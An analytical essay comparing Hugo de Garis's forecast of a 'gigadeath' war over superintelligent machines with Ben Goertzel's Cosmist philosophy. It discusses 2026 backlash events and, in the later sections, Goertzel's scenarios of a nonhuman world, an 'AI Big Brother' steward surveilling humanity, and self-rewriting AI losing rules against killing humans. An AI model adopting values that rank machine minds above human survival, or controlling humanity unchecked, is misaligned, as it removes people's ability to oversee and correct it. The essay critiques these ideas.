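# Hugo de Garis's Artilect War and Ben Goertzel's Cosmism

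## The two men and their two meanings of "Cosmist"

Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, and Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician and AI developer, both expect people to build machines far more intelligent than any human, and both find the prospect attractive. De Garis predicts that a war over whether to build them will kill billions of people late this century. Goertzel expects a largely voluntary transition, in which some people merge with the new technology and others go on living as humans. The two are friends and once worked on the same artificial brain. Both call themselves Cosmists, but they mean different things by the word, and the difference matters to the question of whether a war is inevitable.

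### De Garis and his artificial brains

De Garis, born in Sydney in 1947, studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics, worked in the computer industry in Belgium, and went back to university at 40 for a doctorate in Brussels. His research there began with using neural networks to make stick figures walk. A neural network is a set of simple simulated brain cells joined by connections whose strengths determine what the network does. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a draft of his later book, describes how he set these strengths with a genetic algorithm instead of by hand. He connected each of 16 neurons to all 16, including itself, and wrote each of the 256 connection strengths as 8 bits, so that a string of 2,048 bits described the whole network. He then generated 100 random strings, let each resulting network drive a pair of stick legs on a screen, and measured how far the legs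 walked. He threw away the worst strings and copied the best, making small random changes and swapping some pieces between them. After enough rounds, the legs walked properly.

De Garis's idea of an artificial brain used the same method on a much larger scale. He would evolve thousands of small networks, each for one simple task, and wire them together following a human design. In 1993, at the Japanese telecommunications laboratory ATR near Kyoto, he announced that he would build a brain with a billion neurons by 2001. Most researchers in the field were then working with tens or hundreds of neurons, and people laughed at him. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) described the resulting special-purpose computer in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*. They designed it to evolve a network of about 1,000 neurons in about a second and to run up to 32,000 such networks together,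 with a maximum of 40 million neurons, a twenty-fifth of the original goal. The first brain was meant to control a robot kitten.

He took the work to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, in 2000. Starlab went bankrupt the next year, and Utah State University hired him from September 2001. KurzweilAI's *AI researcher Hugo de Garis joins Utah State University Computer Science department* (2001) quoted him as planning another 20 years of brain building. After 2006 he held posts at Wuhan and Xiamen universities in China, and at Xiamen he ran the Artificial Brain Lab. *The China-Brain Project*, by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues, set out the lab's four-year plan to link between 10,000 and 50,000 evolved networks into a brain for a waist-high walking robot. The project had 10.5 million yuan and about 20 people. In October 2008, six months after it started, they had detectors for faces, shoes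 and mobile phones, and the shoe detector correctly rejected a face about 95% of the time. De Garis retired in 2010, a year before the project was due to end.

### How the war idea grew

In *What If AI Succeeds?*, an article in *AI Magazine*, de Garis (1989) predicted that 21st-century politics would center on which species should be dominant on the planet. He asked for a world conference on what he called the "artilect debate". "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is his word for a machine vastly more intelligent than any human.

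De Garis (1990) named the two sides in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, an article for a philosophy journal. He compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom had thought hard about where splitting the uranium atom might lead. He imagined a faction of "Cosmists", who would leave artilects free to evolve as they wished, and a faction of "Terras" (later "Terrans"), who would resist this at any cost. He foresaw a conflict between them on a "planetary and military scale", but did not yet estimate how many people would die. He thought the conflict might be avoided by shipping the Cosmist scientists to a distant planet to build their machines there, though he already had doubts because the artilects might come back.

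By August 1997, when de Garis gave an interview to *Wired*, he no longer presented leaving Earth as a way to avoid conflict. The programmer Hal Finney summarized the interview for a mailing list on the day it appeared, in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997). In his summary, the Cosmists seek refuge in space to build their artilects, the Terrans go after them to destroy them, and the Cosmists have to arm themselves as fast as they can.

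In the 2001 draft, de Garis added a death toll in the billions, for which he coined the word "gigadeath". He now thought it "almost certain" that the dispute would lead to a major war in the second half of the century. He wrote that he had lain awake looking for a realistic scenario that avoided such a war and had not found one. The finished book came out in 2005. De Garis (2008) condensed the case into eleven pages in *The Artilect War*, for the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis.

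It is hard to tell how sure de Garis was, even within those eleven pages. In the abstract he wrote that the war "will" kill billions. Further on he called the war "likely", and elsewhere he wrote that the dispute "may" lead to war.

The vocabulary, at least, had settled by then. "Species dominance" is the question of whether humans or machines should be the most powerful kind of being on Earth. A Cosmist wants artilects built despite the risk that they destroy humanity. A Terran opposes building them, by force as a last resort. A Cyborg wants to become an artilect by adding machine components to their own brain. *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012) uses the variant "Cyborgist". De Garis alternated between describing the Cyborgs as a third camp and as only a complication. He expects the Terrans to see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect, and to treat both as enemies.

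### Building what he warned about

De Garis openly admitted that he was working toward the machines he feared. In 2001 he wrote, "So publicly I'm Terran", and then, "Privately I'm Cosmist." He would be proud to die as the father of the artificial brain but horrified to be remembered as the father of gigadeath.

He also justified carrying on by arguing that near-human AI was decades away and that robots could take over a good deal of dull and dangerous work in the meantime. He thought people should start the argument early and decide whether to go further once the machines came close to human level. This position is reasonable if humanity can stop at that point. But in the same chapter he wrote that commercial and military momentum made the rise of intelligent robots look "unstoppable" unless a mass political movement opposed it, so his defence of his own work depended on his warnings succeeding.

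His years in China make this harder to defend. The problem is the policy he recommended, since the machines themselves could tell a shoe from a face but were far from godlike and threatened nobody. In the Xiamen report, de Garis urged China to try to dominate the artificial-brain industry and described plans to lobby two ministries for a national agency modeled on NASA, employing thousands of engineers. He expected other countries to copy it quickly. In his conference paper of the same year, he named military rivalry between China and the United States as a reason why neither government could risk holding back. He was proposing the kind of race that he expected to help bring on the war.

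### Goertzel and artificial general intelligence

Goertzel earned a doctorate in mathematics at Temple University in 1989 and taught at universities in the United States, New Zealand and Australia before leaving academia in 1997 to build AI in companies. These include Webmind, Novamente and SingularityNET, a decentralized platform for AI services that he has led since 2017 (Goertzel, 2021). Most of them have aimed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and reason across domains at least as broadly as a human.

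Goertzel did a lot to popularize the phrase "artificial general intelligence." He and his colleague Cassio Pennachin edited a book with that title, published in late 2006, and presented it as giving a name to a previously unnamed body of research. Goertzel also chaired a workshop on the subject in 2006 and founded the annual conference series that began in Memphis in 2008.

He also held posts in organizations where people discussed such futures seriously. UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a profile from around 2008, lists him as Director of Research at the Singularity Institute for AI, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It also lists him as a board member of the World Transhumanist Association, which promotes using technology to enhance human beings and was later renamed Humanity+. Goertzel (2010) wrote in *A Cosmist Manifesto* that he had formerly held the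 institute post and was a board member and former chairman of Humanity+. He was its chairman again in 2021.

### Colleagues

The friendship seems to have grown out of the work. In *Hugo de Garis*, a profile from about 2001, Goertzel wrote that he knew de Garis "a little". He admired de Garis's brain-building computer and was struck that de Garis was "working directly on building brains" while warning about the consequences. Other technologists then sounding alarms, such as Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, worked on things only indirectly related to what they warned about. Goertzel already found de Garis's political forecasts much less convincing than his science. He doubted that another world war would come, but if one did, he expected it to be about religion, money and national pride.

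In June 2006 de Garis joined the advisory board of Novamente, Goertzel's company. Two years later Goertzel co-edited the proceedings that included de Garis's paper on the artilect war. He was also helping with the Chinese artificial brain project. According to the Xiamen report, he and Shi Xiaodong were in charge of the team that was to give the robot speech and understanding. Goertzel lists himself as co-supervisor of the Artificial Brain Lab, and he ran the first AGI summer school at Xiamen in 2009.

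At least six joint papers and chapters followed in 2010. That December, the two men edited a special issue of the journal *Neurocomputing* on artificial brains and contributed a two-part world survey. De Garis was lead author of the part on large-scale brain simulations, and Goertzel of the part on cognitive architectures, which are designs for how the parts of a whole mind fit together. A chapter by de Garis, Chen and Goertzel (2011), in *The China Brain Project*, lists Goertzel's affiliations as Novamente, the Singularity Institute and Xiamen University, so for a time he belonged to both a laboratory building artificial brains and an institute concerned with making superhuman AI safe.

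### An older Cosmism

Neither man was the first to use the word. Russian Cosmism is a loose family of ideas that combines settling space with perfecting humanity and conquering death. Accounts of it usually begin with Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who taught that humanity's common task was to resurrect its ancestors by scientific means. Its best-known figure is the rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who expected life in space to bring immortality and a carefree existence, and who thought that even atoms were in some sense alive. Goertzel dates the movement to the mid-1800s, which is early for Tsiolkovsky, born in 1857. But the movement does resemble Goertzel's own manifesto, which includes among its opening convictions that people will one day bring back the dead by "copying them to the future".

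In 1990 de Garis called his faction Cosmists because the artilects would probably leave this "provincial little planet" for the stars. By 2001 he used the name to refer to the outlook of the faction's members, who consider the loss of one species on one planet small on the scale of the universe.

### One word, two uses

Goertzel discussed his friend de Garis's usage in a short chapter of the manifesto called "A Brief History of 'Cosmism'". He used Wikipedia's definition, which describes a moral philosophy that favours building strong AI and eventually leaving the Earth, and in which the fate of a single species is insignificant beside that of the known universe. Goertzel wrote that this was "generally harmonious" with his own sense of the word, "though not precisely identical". He did not say how the two differed, but added that everyone who had used the term was pushing in the same general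 direction.

One difference is that the borrowed definition leaves out the opponents. De Garis coined "Cosmist" and "Terra" in the same sentence, and he sorts people into the two camps with a yes-or-no question he put to his lecture audiences: should humanity build artilects, despite the risk that they might decide to wipe humanity out? A person's other beliefs about life, death or the universe may explain their answer, but they don't change which camp the person belongs to.

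Goertzel's Cosmism is a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos. By "practical" he meant that it should guide people both in daily life and through the arrival of superhuman machines, so the book has chapters on meditation, work and play alongside those on AI. He chose the name "basically for lack of a better one". He thought "Transhumanism" put too much weight on humanity and "Singularitarianism" committed him to one class of futures. He wrote that there is "no litmus test" for being a Cosmist, and he counted anyone who agrees with a good part of the book and with its spirit.

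The two groups overlap, but many people would belong to only one. Someone who shares Goertzel's hopes for other minds but would not build artilects at the present level of risk could be a Cosmist by his standard, yet would still vote with the Terrans in de Garis's lecture hall. De Garis would count as a Cosmist anyone who would build artilects regardless of what happened to other people, but such a person would fit poorly with Goertzel's philosophy, which includes compassion among its principles. Goertzel's version also has much in common with the Cyborg position. His manifesto opens with ten convictions, adapted from a list by the futurist Giulio Prisco, and the first two are that humans will merge with technology and that people will be able to upload their minds into machines.

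This matters because de Garis's forecast of war depends on people sorting themselves into two hostile sides. Being a Cosmist in Goertzel's sense doesn't require having an enemy. He put "enemies" in quotation marks when referring to people who reject Cosmism, and wrote that battles with them were probably not the best way to reach its goals.

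## De Garis's argument that the dispute ends in war

De Garis expects a war among humans, not between humans and machines. He told Bruno Bayley in an interview for Vice that he thinks people will become frightened before the machines become really smart, and will then fight one another over whether to keep developing them. His 2008 conference paper gives the most compact account of how that would happen, and the 2001 draft of his book explains the motives.

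### From household robots to world war

The reasoning of de Garis in the 2008 paper comes down to six steps:

1. Artilects become possible. Neuroscientists work out how the brain's circuits produce intelligence, and engineers copy the circuits into much faster hardware.
2. Rivalry makes artilects hard to stop. Artificial brains for robots become the world's largest industry, and China and the United States race to build robot soldiers.
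3. Opinion splits. Each year's robots come closer to their owners in intelligence, people ask whether to put a limit on it, and political parties form around the answers.
4. The Terrans see a closing window. Artilects and advanced Cyborgs would easily win any fight, so the Terrans have to strike before they exist.
5. The Cosmists, who have been reading the Terrans' arguments, arm themselves and hit back.
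6. Both sides use late 21st-century weapons, and billions die.

The Terrans act out of fear of a risk they cannot measure. In the 2001 draft, de Garis wrote that artilects might regard humans as people regard mosquitoes. Artilects might instead treat humans kindly, as their parents, but nobody could be certain, and the only way to eliminate the risk is never to build them. Terrans would therefore think it justifiable to kill "a few hundred or a few million" Cosmists to protect billions of people. The Cosmists would value one artilect as highly as a trillion trillion humans.

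De Garis expects the violence to start small, with assassinations of the heads of brain-building companies and arson at robot factories. In his scenario, the Terrans then seize the world government, which he thinks will probably exist by mid-century, and begin a purge, planning to kill millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists are ready for them, and the purge turns into a war.

De Garis's usual precedent is the dispute over who should own capital, which divided the 20th century into capitalist and communist camps. The precedent is awkward for his argument because the two camps never fought an all-out war with each other, even though they fought many smaller wars and spent four decades armed against each other, each convinced that the other was a mortal threat.

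### How much faster than a brain

De Garis calls artilects "godlike" on the strength of some arithmetic. He takes a human brain to have about 10¹¹ neurons, each with connections to about 10⁴ others, and each connection signaling at up to 10 bits a second:

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits per second

De Garis assumes that each atom in the machine can store one bit and switch it in a femtosecond, a quadrillionth of a second. A handheld object contains about 10²⁴ atoms, each switching 10¹⁵ times a second, so it would process 10³⁹ bits per second, which he gives as roughly 10⁴⁰. That is 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion, times his figure for the brain. An artilect the size of an asteroid would reach 10⁵² bits per second, 10³⁶ times the brain's figure. He was casual with these exponents. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001) he put the asteroid's rate at 10⁵⁵, although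 the number of atoms he gave there implies a rate of 10⁵¹.

Switching speed counts the elementary operations a machine performs, whatever they achieve, so it does not measure intelligence. A machine that only counted upward could score as highly as one that proved theorems. On many hard problems, performance also improves much less than speed does. In a game with 30 legal moves at every turn, for example, a program that examines every possible continuation could look only about 16 moves further ahead if it became 10²⁴ times faster.

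De Garis accepted that speed and size alone do not make a machine intelligent. He called them "prerequisites" in the 2001 essay, and in 2008 he noted that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's processing rate but "far from being intelligent by human standards". He expected neuroscience to supply what was missing. His calculation does show that physics allows far more computing capacity than the human brain has, but it does not make clear what it would mean for a machine to be trillions of trillions of times smarter than a person.

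His timetable for the hardware was wrong. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to deliver one bit per atom by about 2020. In 2017 an IBM team did store a bit on a single holmium atom, but only in a laboratory, using a scanning tunneling microscope at a temperature close to absolute zero. The largest solid-state drives on sale in 2020 held about 100 terabytes, or less than 10¹⁵ bits, about a billionth of what he expected a handheld device to hold. The error does limited damage to his argument, because the Terrans need only fear a machine that is clearly smarter than they are, and developers have come a long way toward that with ordinary chips.

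### Why Cyborgs do not settle it

In the 2001 draft, de Garis called it naive to think that people could avoid the dispute by becoming artilects themselves, because this would work only if all of humanity made the change at the same rate. Anyone who lagged behind or refused would live among beings of vastly greater power.

De Garis illustrated the Terran reaction with the example of a mother who adds a grain of computing matter to her newborn's brain. The grain has trillions of times the brain's capacity, so only about a trillionth of the child's thinking is still human. To a Terran, she has killed her baby and put "an artilect in human disguise" in its place. Terrans could not easily tell a Cyborg from a human at a distance, which would frighten them more. In the 2008 paper, he added that the growing presence of Cyborgs would bring the first strike closer.

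The point about unequal rates is good, but the story of the baby is weaker because it goes from no enhancement to almost total replacement in a single operation. In *Transhumanism*, a short reply to de Garis, Notaro (2014) pointed out that people already alter their minds with antidepressants and caffeine. He suggested that most may come to accept gene therapy or a wireless link to a computer as normal. If enhancement arrives in small steps, many families will include people at several stages of it, and the Terrans may struggle to decide who counts as an enemy. Notaro concluded that a gigadeath war is not inevitable. But much of his reply appeals to both sides not to start one, and it deals mainly with enhanced humans, whereas the Terrans' first fear is of machines with no human part.

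### When a first strike would pay

De Garis's Terrans justify the first strike by counting lives: millions die so that billions can live. De Garis did not put a probability on extermination, so the numbers here are illustrations and not his. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive, that a purge would kill 5 million of them, and that it would certainly prevent artilects. If only people now living count, the purge saves more lives than it costs when

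probability of extermination × 8 billion > 5 million

which is true of any probability above about 0.06%. It would not take much fear to get a Terran there.

But de Garis also predicts that the purge will set off a war that kills billions. If the war kills 3 billion, the threshold rises to 37.5%. If the war has only an even chance of stopping the artilects, and the survivors still face the danger when it fails, the threshold is about 55%. Some Terrans might think the risk was that high, but many who would support the purge would have no reason to support the war. De Garis's predicted death toll therefore weakens the motive he gives them. He noticed the irony, and in the 2001 draft he called it a "tragic conclusion" that humanity would kill itself off, or almost, to avoid the risk of annihilation. He did not ask whether the Terrans would notice it too and hold back.

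Counting future generations changes the result again. If extinction would also prevent a trillion people from ever being born, and the survivors of a war could rebuild, then a war that kills 3 billion would save more lives than it takes once the risk of extinction exceeds about 0.3%. This restores the Terrans' motive for war, but the Cosmists can add future artilects to their side of the sum, each worth a trillion trillion humans, and then no number of human deaths makes any difference. The answer depends almost entirely on whose future lives each side chooses to count. The sum also omits the ordinary belief that mass murder is wrong, which would stop most people long before they considered the probabilities.

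### Why the two sides might not bargain

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that both sides know in advance that they will lose something by fighting, so there should be some agreement that both would prefer to war. An explanation of war has to show what stops them from reaching it. In the usual account of preventive war, a declining power attacks a rising one while it still can. This account doesn't explain why the rising power, which has every reason to avoid a war while it is weak, doesn't offer concessions to keep the peace.

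Fearon answers that the rising power cannot commit itself to keeping its promises. It will have an incentive to break them once it is strong, and the declining power knows this. Powell (2006) argued that the commitment problems Fearon described share one basic mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

De Garis's first strike fits this pattern closely. The Cosmists could promise to stop at some level of machine intelligence but would be tempted to exceed it, and artilects, once built, could ignore a treaty they had not signed. This is a stronger argument than the one de Garis gave Bayley, that the decision is binary because people either build artilects or don't. Fearon accepted that some issues may not allow compromise, but found this a less compelling explanation of war because negotiators can usually trade concessions on something else. The dispute over artilects also has intermediate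 positions. De Garis himself raised the idea of a legal limit on machine intelligence, and in 1990 he suggested building the machines on a distant planet.

A limit would hold only if the Terrans could detect a violation in time to act on it. If an artilect fits in the hand, as de Garis imagined, they probably couldn't. Inspectors would have a much easier job with the leading AI systems of 2026, because companies train them in data centers too large to hide.

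De Garis's world government would also help the two sides keep an agreement. Fearon's commitment problems arise where no authority can police agreements, and a government powerful enough to be worth overthrowing in a coup ought to be able to inspect laboratories. The world government is also hard to reconcile with the second step of the argument, in which rivalry between China and the United States drives the construction of artilects. De Garis could reply that the rivalry has this effect before the two countries come under one government, but then his argument requires the Terrans to wait until afterward to act.

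*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build superhuman AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Such a war is easier to imagine than de Garis's because states already have armies and no treaty binds them as tightly as a world government could. But each state would fight to stop a rival from getting the machines first, so both governments could be Cosmist.

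### The death toll

De Garis gets his estimate of billions of deaths by extending a graph of death tolls from major wars. He gives 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, and continues the curve to the late 21st century. If deaths kept growing at the average rate from 1815 to 1945, taking 75 million for the Second World War, a major war in 2080 would kill 6 to 7 billion people, consistent with his estimate.

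However, the result depends heavily on his starting figure. Historians usually estimate that the Napoleonic Wars killed several million people, and starting from 5 million lowers the figure for 2080 to about 1.25 billion. He also left out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed perhaps 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s. That matches his figure for the First World War, which was fought half a century later with much more advanced weapons.

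Three very large wars are too few to establish a trend, and a larger sample does not show one. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset analyzed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, most of them small and a few enormous. He found that a constant risk of very large wars could explain both the violence of 1914 to 1945 and the relative quiet afterward. Under that model, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is more than a thousand years. However, Clauset counted only battle deaths, while de Garis's totals include civilians. No model of past wars can account for weapons that nobody has used yet.

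De Garis's argument would be stronger without the graph. Nuclear weapons could already kill people on the scale he describes, so a war between great powers might cause gigadeath whatever they were fighting about. The graph cannot show how likely such a war is or whether artilects would be the cause.

### A short war, or none

In *Robot wars*, a BioEd Online interview, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that machine intelligence in strategy and weapons would come to "characterize military power". Kurzweil expects intelligent machines to be good for humanity. According to de Garis's essay *The Coming Artilect War* (2012), he thinks the Terrans would lose "a quick no-contest battle", because the side with artilects would be so much more intelligent. De Garis replied that this is why the Terrans must strike first, while the two sides are still about equally intelligent.

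The reply is consistent, but it leaves the Terrans with a nearly impossible task. They would lose if they waited for proof of the danger, so they would have to win support for killing millions of people while the danger was still in doubt and the machines were no smarter than their owners. They would also start at a military disadvantage, since de Garis expects Cosmism to be entrenched in the defense ministries. In his scenario, they overcome this by first capturing the world government, but he does not explain how.

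Giulio Prisco, whose list of convictions Goertzel adapted for his manifesto, was confident that the Cosmists would not start a war. He argued that humanity is "gradually becoming gentler and more compassionate", and cited its growing kindness to animals as evidence (quoted in Abbott 2012, *Transhumanism's Dark Side*). He imagined the Cosmists leaving for the stars and keeping an embassy on Earth for any Terrans who wanted to join them later.

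Abbott found the picture of coexistence attractive but did not believe the premise. Abbott answered that people today support the largest meat industry in history, and that most have stopped killing animals only because slaughterhouse workers do it for them. Abbott also objected that Prisco left out the harm that governments and companies do with technology, and that this omission made people who attack scientists look simply irrational.

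Abbott is right that Prisco's evidence is poor, but that is not evidence that there will be a war. A bigger problem with Prisco's argument is that the Terrans strike first in de Garis's scenario, so peaceful Cosmists would not prevent the war. Moving to the stars would not necessarily calm the Terrans either, since they could worry, as de Garis did in 1990, that the artilects might come back.

### The forecast and the record to December 2026

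De Garis dated the war to the second half of the century, so nothing that has happened by 2026 can refute him, but some of the earlier steps should be visible by now. He was largely right about one of them, the rivalry between China and the United States. Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, partly for military reasons. In 2001 he also expected the artilect question to be on everyone's mind within a few years, but that took about two decades, and chatbots did more to bring it about than household robots.

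De Garis bases his claim that opinion is split on votes he held at his lectures. He first expected about 10% of the audience to side with the Cosmists, but the votes were close to even, at 50/50 or 60/40 one way or the other. He took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be. But people who go to hear a builder of artificial brains are not typical of humanity. He also reported that most of them were, like him, highly ambivalent. People who see both sides may split evenly when forced to choose without being close to forming two hostile camps.

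The result was much more lopsided in an October 2026 AP-NORC poll on a different question, in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The 64% may not all be Terrans, since someone who wants a slower pace may still want the machines eventually. But majorities in both parties chose "too fast", so on this question Americans have not divided into two equal camps or along party lines.

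Opponents of rapid AI development have mainly used elections and lawsuits. After the US midterm elections of November 2026, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that campaign groups favoring AI safety had done well and the industry's groups poorly. It thought strong legislation had become much more likely, although AI had decided few votes outside some local contests. That month, Claims Journal reported that nonprofits including Public Citizen had sued five companies to block further development of the most advanced models, which is close to what the Terrans want.

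There has also been violence of the kind de Garis predicted. On April 10, 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026), an attacker threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set a gate alight. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, who they say went on to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. The authorities say he was carrying a document that discussed AI and "our impending extinction", which is the Terrans' central fear.

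Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that the accused pleaded not guilty. New details about his mental health came out at a July hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Gunfire also struck Altman's home within days of the firebombing, Barr (2026) reported in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*.

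Ellis and colleagues described a surge of threats against AI companies and their staff, but only one "serious attempt at harm" by mid-July. AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) describes a later threat, in which a man told the chatbot, apparently as a joke, that he would blow up the headquarters of its developer, Anthropic. The organizations that might lead a Terran movement have distanced themselves from violence. The Future of Life Institute, which warns of grave dangers from AI, condemned the attack on Altman's home. PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful systems, said the accused had posted on its online forum but had no role in the group.

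Other disputes have led to a few attacks without escalating to a coup and a purge. Fearon mentions abortion as an issue on which compromise might be impossible. Many of its opponents in the United States regard it as the killing of millions, and a few extremists have murdered doctors and clinic staff. But the great majority have spent the past half-century campaigning, voting and going to court.

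## Goertzel's case for superhuman AI in "A Cosmist Manifesto"

De Garis's Cosmists accept the risk to humanity because they value artilects far above people. Goertzel's manifesto begins with the more basic questions of what minds are and what makes anything valuable, and it reaches superhuman machines only two-thirds of the way through. By then he has made much of his case, because he has defined both minds and values without mentioning human beings. He thought he might disagree with parts of the book himself "in a decade or a year or maybe even a month".

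### Minds as patterns

Goertzel defines a pattern as something that represents a more complicated thing in a simpler way. He defines a mind as the set of patterns associated with an intelligent system, one that can achieve complex goals. This definition does not require neurons. Goertzel thinks that if engineers copied all the patterns of a man's mind into a computer, the result would very likely be the same man, in the sense that he is the same man at 4:15 as he was at 4:14.

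Goertzel treats the self as one more pattern, the mind's habitual picture of itself. The picture covers only part of the mind, but the mind mistakes that part for the whole. Someone who changed by 1% a year for a billion years would end up with nothing in common with the person who started. Goertzel would still count this as survival, provided the change was smooth and the self felt at each stage that it was continuing. On this view, a human could grow into a superhuman mind without dying.

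Goertzel also accepts panpsychism, the view that everything, even a rock, has some awareness, so he would not consider a universe of machines dead. This is not very reassuring, since the same is true of a universe of rocks. He prizes people's reflective consciousness, which he calls "gloriously different" from anything in rocks, and panpsychism does not imply that a machine would have it. He also calls panpsychism the only view of awareness that avoids complex contradictions. But it has a well-known problem, which is that nobody has explained how the faint awareness of many small parts adds up to the single awareness of a person.

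The ten convictions he adapted from Prisco describe where he hopes this will lead. Minds will merge with one another and with AIs, live in virtual worlds, and enjoy an abundance of wealth and experience. Prisco explained that "will" expressed an intention and did not mean any of it was inevitable. The first conviction also allows for people who decline, since some of us "will continue to be humans".

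### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel's three values apply to any kind of mind. Growth is the creation of new patterns from old ones. Joy, an idea he took from the psychologist Paulhan, is the feeling of increasing unity or order. Goertzel thinks a cosmos without separate individuals could still contain joy and growth, but not choice.

He had arrived at this list six years earlier, in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004), by starting with happiness alone and adding values to fix the problems he found. He added growth because, if only happiness counted, the best universe might be a single "universal orgasm" in which minds no longer existed. He then added choice because joy and growth alone would give little reason to keep humans, who are far less happy than a mind could be and are "basically begging to be transcended". Those two values would also permit the painless killing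 of unhappy or unproductive minds to make room for better ones.

Human survival therefore depends on how much weight choice carries, and Goertzel did not treat choice as absolute. When two beings want incompatible things, he would side with the one whose choice brings more happiness and growth to the universe. He considered a stricter principle, under which minds would get what they chose wherever possible, and joy and growth would matter only in settling conflicts. He liked it less because minds might then choose to spend eternity in private video games.

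Goertzel had an engineering reason for keeping the values so general. A superhuman AI would rewrite itself many times, and he thought a specific rule such as "Don't kill humans" would probably be lost in the process, while an abstract principle might survive. This was his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was working on friendly AI, AI designed to stay benevolent to humans even as it rewrites and improves itself.

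Goertzel presented this as an intuition for experiments to test. Even if he is right, the principle that survives might not do people much good, because the more abstract a principle is, the less it rules out. A machine could keep "joy, growth and choice" through a thousand rewrites while changing what it counts as joy, or whether it considers a human decision the kind of choice that matters.

### Reasons to build and reasons to wait

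Goertzel expects superhuman AI to help people with death, disease and scarcity, but he admits that narrower programs could probably do a fairly good job of that. His deeper reason is that helping new minds come into existence has intrinsic value, just as helping other humans does, because those minds will know joy and growth beyond human capacity.

The comparison is open to dispute, because a person who needs help is worse off without it, while a mind that is never built doesn't exist to be worse off. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that morality favors making existing people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. Those who agree with him will see no duty to build superhuman minds, let alone one that could justify putting existing people at risk.

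Goertzel also predicts, without giving evidence, that the vast majority of people will choose to become such minds once they can, which would leave few humans for the machines to displace. In 2004 he was much less hopeful about improving people's brains or genes, because so many people thought it was a bad idea and were unlikely to change their minds, although he also noted that people eventually embrace nearly every technology. He wrote then that one practical advantage of AGI was that a small group could build it and affect the whole world, whatever most people thought.

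Goertzel's best argument is that if well-meaning developers delay, others might build superhuman AI first, so the most ethical course may be to move quickly toward beneficial technology. He concedes that it would almost surely make sense to proceed very differently in a peaceful world where a benevolent committee decided which technologies to pursue. In the actual world, many groups are working without coordination, and some of them want weapons.

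He calls this argument strong but "not unassailable". One problem is that every competitor can use it. Each believes its own project is the beneficial one, and by hurrying, they create the race that each cites as its reason to hurry. The argument also holds only while coordination isn't feasible. If governments could agree to slow down and check on one another, Goertzel's concession would be a reason to go slower.

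An extreme version is that humans are too unreliable to handle what they are inventing and need an "AI babysitter". Goertzel left this as a question in 2010, but in 2004 he had described such a machine at length, calling it "AI Big Brother" and the "Singularity Steward". It would be a bit smarter than people and would not seek to improve itself. It would keep human life roughly as it is, with less disease and hunger, and watch everyone for signs of dangerous research, perhaps by scanning their brains. Goertzel disliked the idea but thought it might turn out to be the best option. It would stop artilects, as the Terrans want, but only by putting a machine in charge of humanity.

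Goertzel's tone on the risks varies from chapter to chapter. In one he writes, "Transhuman AGI? Bring it on!", though he wants developers to design it with proper values first. In a later chapter, on building "gods", he says that people do not yet thoroughly understand the risks and benefits and probably never will. He writes that Cosmism "doesn't advocate jumping rashly into such an enterprise", and that much more study is needed to know whether and when building a god is the best thing to do.

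These passages are compatible if the research comes first. In 2004, Goertzel planned to study AI below human level, present the findings to the public, and then choose between the steward and an AI that improves itself without limit. But experiments on weaker machines may reveal little about much stronger ones. Goertzel himself says people can no more predict what a god would do than a cockroach can predict an election.

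### The choice between two worlds

In the chapter "Does Cosmism Advocate Human Extinction?", Goertzel's first answer is no. He argues that joy, growth and choice could exist without people but are compatible with them, and that abolishing humans by force would violate choice. He wants humans to transform themselves into something more joyful, but he opposes forcing this on anyone who would rather remain a "legacy human", his term for a person who keeps the present human body and mind.

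He then adds the condition that Cosmists should not allow legacy humans to diminish the joy, growth and choice of others. Because these three values may conflict, he expects that some balancing will probably always be needed. He imagines a choice between a static, depressing, fascist society dominated by humans and a joyful, growing, free world without humans, and writes that the Cosmist answer is "obviously" the second. He adds that if humanity's persistence violently contradicted higher values, "then the values would win".

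Many people who are fond of humanity might reluctantly agree, because the example changes two things at once, comparing a terrible world with humans to a wonderful one without them. A harder test, which Goertzel does not discuss, would compare a free and fairly happy human world with a nonhuman one that had a thousand times as much joy and growth. Adding up his values would again favor the nonhuman world, unless choice had enough weight to change the result. Goertzel also doesn't say what happened to the humans in his example. By his own values, it matters a great deal whether they transformed themselves or machines killed them.

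Goertzel thinks such a choice is extremely unlikely to arise, because humans will be too weak to disturb the happiness of superhuman minds even if they want to. That removes one motive for getting rid of humans but leaves another, since they use matter and energy that other minds could put to different purposes. Goertzel had considered this in 2004, and wrote that people's choices would still be "respected and figured into the equation".

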